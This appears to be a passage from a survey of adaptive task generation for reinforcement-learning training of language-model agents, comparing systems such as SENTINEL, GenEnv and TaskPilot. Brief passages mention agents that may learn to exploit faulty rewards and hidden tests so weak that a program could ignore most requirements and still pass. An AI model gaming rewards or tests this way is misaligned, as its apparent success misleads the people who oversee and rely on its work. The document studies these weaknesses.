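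In SwS, a larger language model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, lists the concepts behind each problem that the model in training failed. SwS recombines concepts that often occur together in the same branch of mathematics, and the larger model writes new problems around them. Branches with higher failure rates get more new problems. SwS uses the failed problems but not the wrong solutions, so it can't distinguish a forgotten formula from an arithmetic error. It also records weaknesses only once, before the main training on new problems.

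SENTINEL keeps reading transcripts throughout training. Its response depends on the agent's results for each task:

- If all eight attempts succeed, it writes a harder variant that tests the same rule.
- If two full groups contain no success, it finds the step where the agent goes wrong and writes an easier task around that step alone.
- If the agent succeeds only sometimes, it groups the failures by type of mistake and writes new tasks for each type.

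SENTINEL also writes a few tasks about rules that no existing task covers. In the banking experiments with the larger agent, it builds four new tasks after every 128 attempts. It makes more of them with whichever approach has recently produced more mixed groups. Another language model, Kimi-K3, analyses the transcripts and writes the tasks.

Other systems differ in what they extract from a transcript. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) selects transcripts in which the agent failed a task it had recently solved, gave mixed results or used a rare sequence of actions. A language model then returns to the environment, tries other actions near the problem and turns what it finds into tasks. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a coding agent's transcripts as short descriptions of recurring mistakes and useful repair strategies, called "skills", and uses them to write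 new repair tasks.

The approach is also used outside reinforcement learning. *EvoMCP* (2026) uses a model's attempts to decide which tasks to develop further, then fine-tunes the model on successful demonstrations. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific foundation model whose training system uses failed attempts to change the next set of tasks.

### From one failed transcript to a new task

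A published example from SENTINEL follows a banking agent through most of its training.

1. The agent fails. A customer with three accounts asks it to check the November cash-machine fees, which contain nine errors. The agent succeeds in one of its first eight attempts.
2. Kimi-K3 finds the mistake. The agent corrects most of the errors but misses one, a $15.00 fee on a $400 foreign withdrawal. The correct fee is 3%, or $12.00.
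3. Kimi-K3 writes a new task. A different customer points out an obvious error, a $3.00 fee charged twice, and asks the agent to check the rest. An agent that stops after the obvious error will miss a $600 foreign withdrawal with a fee of $20.00 instead of $18.00.
4. The agent practises. It succeeds in five to seven of every eight attempts at the new task until it masters it at training step 44.
5. The original task improves, then gets worse. The next two groups of attempts at the original task have five and four successes. Later the agent starts to miscount one account's free withdrawals, and SENTINEL builds three more tasks around that mistake. At step 42, the agent succeeds in only two of eight attempts at the original task.

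Each rate comes from only eight attempts, and the agent was also practising the original task, so the new task may not have caused the early improvement. The later decline shows why a generator may need to return to a task that the agent seemed to be learning.

### Adjusting tasks to a success rate

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a simulator alongside the agent. Both start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The simulator writes a batch of variations on a task, the agent attempts them, and the simulator gets the reward

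$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\!\left(-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\right)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the batch that the agent solved and $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward falls. The aim is to stay near the maximum of $p(1-p)$, the learnability score. The agent trains with GRPO, while the simulator learns by imitating its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward.

The simulator learns only from batches with success rates between 40% and 60%. If $\beta$ were 10, rewards in that range would be between 0.90 and 1, so the best of these batches would get only about 10% more weight than the worst. Discarding batches outside that range probably matters more than the exact reward.

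A success rate for a whole batch has the same weakness as Koprulu and colleagues' success rate for a whole scene. A batch gets the highest reward even if the agent always solves half of the variations and never solves the rest. During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 14% to between 40% and 60%, but this doesn't show how many individual tasks the agent solved about half the time.

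TaskPilot measures the difficulty of each task separately. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) used it in *FrogNano* to train a 4-billion-parameter coding agent. A language model starts from real software and writes a request, a reference solution and hidden tests. The current agent attempts the task several times. If it succeeds too often or too rarely, the language model revises the task and the agent tries again.

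In one example, Kim and colleagues changed only the wording of the request. The agent had to find the narrowest interval that contained a given share of some data. It never succeeded when the request didn't specify whether the endpoints counted, and succeeded half the time when the request did. When the request also named the faulty code and the input that broke it, the agent always succeeded.

The first version's difficulty wasn't useful, because the agent had to guess what the tests required. Tuning by success rate alone could favour such tasks. If a request had two reasonable interpretations and the agent picked each half the time, its success rate would be 50%, and training would teach it to guess which one the tests required.

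The table compares four of these systems.

| | SwS | SENTINEL | GenEnv | TaskPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored record | Accuracy on each problem during early training | Results and transcripts for each task | Success rate of each batch | Current agent's attempts at each candidate task |
| Source of new tasks | Concepts from failed problems | Mistakes found in transcripts | Simulator trained towards 50% success | Real software, with tasks revised towards a target success rate |
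| Main filter | Quality ratings, agreement between answers, suitable difficulty | Quoted rules, a working solution, independent review | Correct format and a checker that runs | Tests that fail before the reference solution and pass after it |
| Agent's training | GRPO | GRPO | GRPO | DPPO, a variant of GRPO |

### Checking that a task is valid

*AutoGym* (2026) criticizes recent systems for usually writing a task before confirming that it has a valid solution. SwS, for example, produced a geometry problem in which $D$ is the midpoint of $BC$ but $BD$ is 3 longer than $DC$. No such triangle exists, yet the problem came with a reference answer of 15/2.

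SwS checks for such problems in two ways. First, a reasoning model answers each problem several times, and the program keeps the problem only if at least half of the answers agree. The agent then attempts the problem, and the program keeps it only if the agent's accuracy falls within a set range, such as 25% to 75%. The agent never gave the answer 15/2, so the second check would remove the triangle problem. Liang and colleagues argue that this check also removes problems with wrong reference answers, because the agent rarely makes the same mistake as the model that wrote them. The check would miss mistakes that both models make.

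*SynCo* (2026) also asks for independent solutions and checks whether a problem is too similar to recent ones. Its generator loses 0.5 points for every problem that fails these checks, so it learns to avoid writing such problems.

When a task involves tools, a program can run the reference solution. SENTINEL first finds the bank's relevant rules and quotes them word for word. It then writes the correct tool calls, runs them on a fresh database and asks a separate language model to review the task. It accepted 97 of 114 tasks in one banking run. For some of its tasks, *Agent-World* (2026) runs a sequence of tool calls first and then writes a request that they would satisfy.

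A working solution shows that a task is possible, but the checker may still reject other correct solutions. Wang and colleagues found this problem in the published banking benchmark they used. The tool for closing an account saves an optional reason, and the checker compares the whole database with the reference solution's. The reference solution left the reason blank, so any agent that gave one failed. They corrected this and several similar faults before running their experiments.

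A checker can also accept attempts that it should reject. In TaskPilot's five sets of tasks, the hidden tests covered on average only 28% to 38% of the requirements in a request, so a program could ignore many requirements and still pass. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) looks for both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections by having several different agents attempt each task. If the checker's verdict conflicts with other assessments of the attempt, the generator revises the checker.

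### Comparisons with fixed and untargeted tasks

The next table compares adaptive task generation with simpler alternatives. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, AppWorld tests agents that operate simulated apps, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues. The scores are percentages.

| System | Test | Alternative training tasks | Alternative | Full system |
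|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | Banking | Original tasks only | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| SENTINEL | Banking | New tasks written without a diagnosis | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| SENTINEL | Banking | New tasks written once, from the starting agent's attempts | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| SENTINEL | Banking | 486 new tasks not based on the agent's failures | 58.3 | 60.8 |
| CoEvolve | AppWorld and BFCL | New tasks from random exploration | 45.4 | 49.4 |
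| Socratic-SWE | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks written without skills from transcripts | 46.2 | 50.4 |
| GenEnv | BFCL | 3.3 times as much new data from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8 | 45.8 |
| TaskPilot, first round | SWE-bench Verified | About 300 real tasks of suitable difficulty | 48.0 | 49.1 |

The full system does best in every comparison, but the banking test has only 40 tasks with three attempts each. SENTINEL's lead over training on the original tasks is six successes out of 120 attempts. Wang and colleagues also report each agent's score from whichever saved version did best on the test, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. SENTINEL did beat the same baseline in their three other settings, by 2.5 to 5.0 points.

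Training on a fixed set of tasks, written once from the starting agent's attempts, produced only about a fifth of SENTINEL's gain. Late in training, the agent failed every attempt in 49% of its groups of attempts on these tasks, compared with 23% for tasks that SENTINEL wrote during training. This fixed set is the closest equivalent to a test that the CAT experiments did not include, in which a fixed set of attacks would target the agent's own early driving.

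Wang and colleagues also saved the tasks from every stage of one SENTINEL run and made them all available to a new agent from the start. This agent scored 56.7%. It failed every attempt in 43% of its groups on the reused tasks, which suggests that many came too early. This experiment is the closest test so far of whether the order of the tasks matters as well as their variety. But the saved tasks targeted another agent's mistakes, and the result differs from SENTINEL's by only five successes.

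These tests control for the amount of training better than for the total resources used. SENTINEL also uses Kimi-K3 to analyse transcripts and write tasks, and CoEvolve's extra steps take 10% to 13% of its total running time.

The simplest control for GenEnv is a simulator that writes new tasks in every round but is never trained. GenEnv beat it by 12.3%, so training the simulator seems to help. GenEnv's larger headline gain, from 14.2% to 54.5% on household tasks in the text-based benchmark ALFWorld, compares the trained agent with the original model, so it includes the effect of all the training.

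Liang and colleagues trained their baseline for as many steps as SwS, but only on the original problems. SwS raised the average score by 10.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. These averages include two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with few questions, scored on a single attempt at each question. Using the reported averages over 32 attempts for those two tests reduces the gains to about 8.3 and 4.3 points.

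The comparison also mixes the effect of targeting weaknesses with the effect of adding 40,000 problems. To separate them, Liang and colleagues chose 40,000 existing problems from a larger collection, either for similarity to the model's failures or at random. The similar problems led to higher scores. The model soon solved most of the random ones every time, so they stopped contributing to training.

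### Repetition and forgetting

New tasks can become repetitive when they all come from the same source. Socratic-SWE raised its agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.6 points in the first round of training but by only 0.4 in the fifth. Xiao and colleagues explain that its skills already covered most of what could be learned from the fixed set of software projects, so new tasks were increasingly redundant.

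TaskPilot's first attempt at a fifth round also produced weaker gains. Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger task-writing model and lowered the target success rate from 50% to anything above zero and up to 50%. The share of tasks that were mainly bug fixes fell to 41%, from 85% in the first round, and the agent's score rose from 59.1% to 61.5%. Because they changed the model and the target at the same time, it is unclear which change helped.

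Yang and colleagues checked for repetition in CoEvolve by measuring how similar each generated task was to its closest validation task. Most were only moderately similar, so they are unlikely to have been copied from the validation set, but the generated tasks could still resemble one another.

Xiao and colleagues compared Socratic-SWE with five other self-training methods, each with 36,000 generated tasks. Four of those five solved one to three fewer of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified after the third round than after the second. These declines are small, but the same four methods also declined on two related tests. Xiao and colleagues suggest that some of the methods may have collapsed onto a narrow range of tasks or learned to exploit faulty rewards.

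Forgetting is easier to identify. CoEvolve's average score fell from 49.4% to 45.2% when Yang and colleagues removed the transcripts of tasks the agent had recently solved but now failed. Removing either of the other two kinds of transcript lowered the score by only about two points. Even with the full system, the agent doesn't retain everything it would learn from ordinary training. On AppWorld, it solved 17% of test tasks that an agent trained with GRPO alone had failed, but failed 10% that the GRPO-only agent had solved.

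An agent can also lose useful habits while its overall score rises. Kim and colleagues' coding agent almost stopped making several tool calls at once, which it had done more often in the second round. After they trained it further on transcripts that showed this habit, its average steps per task fell from 54 to 37, but its score also fell, from 61.5% to 59.6%. In a separate test, training on a mixture of transcripts from the latest agent and earlier versions raised the score to 62.3%.

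*Role-Agent* (2026) takes the simpler approach of reusing existing tasks. When the agent makes a mistake, a language model searches for earlier tasks that the agent failed for similar reasons and selects them for more practice. This avoids the risk of writing an invalid task, but it can't produce situations that the existing tasks don't contain.
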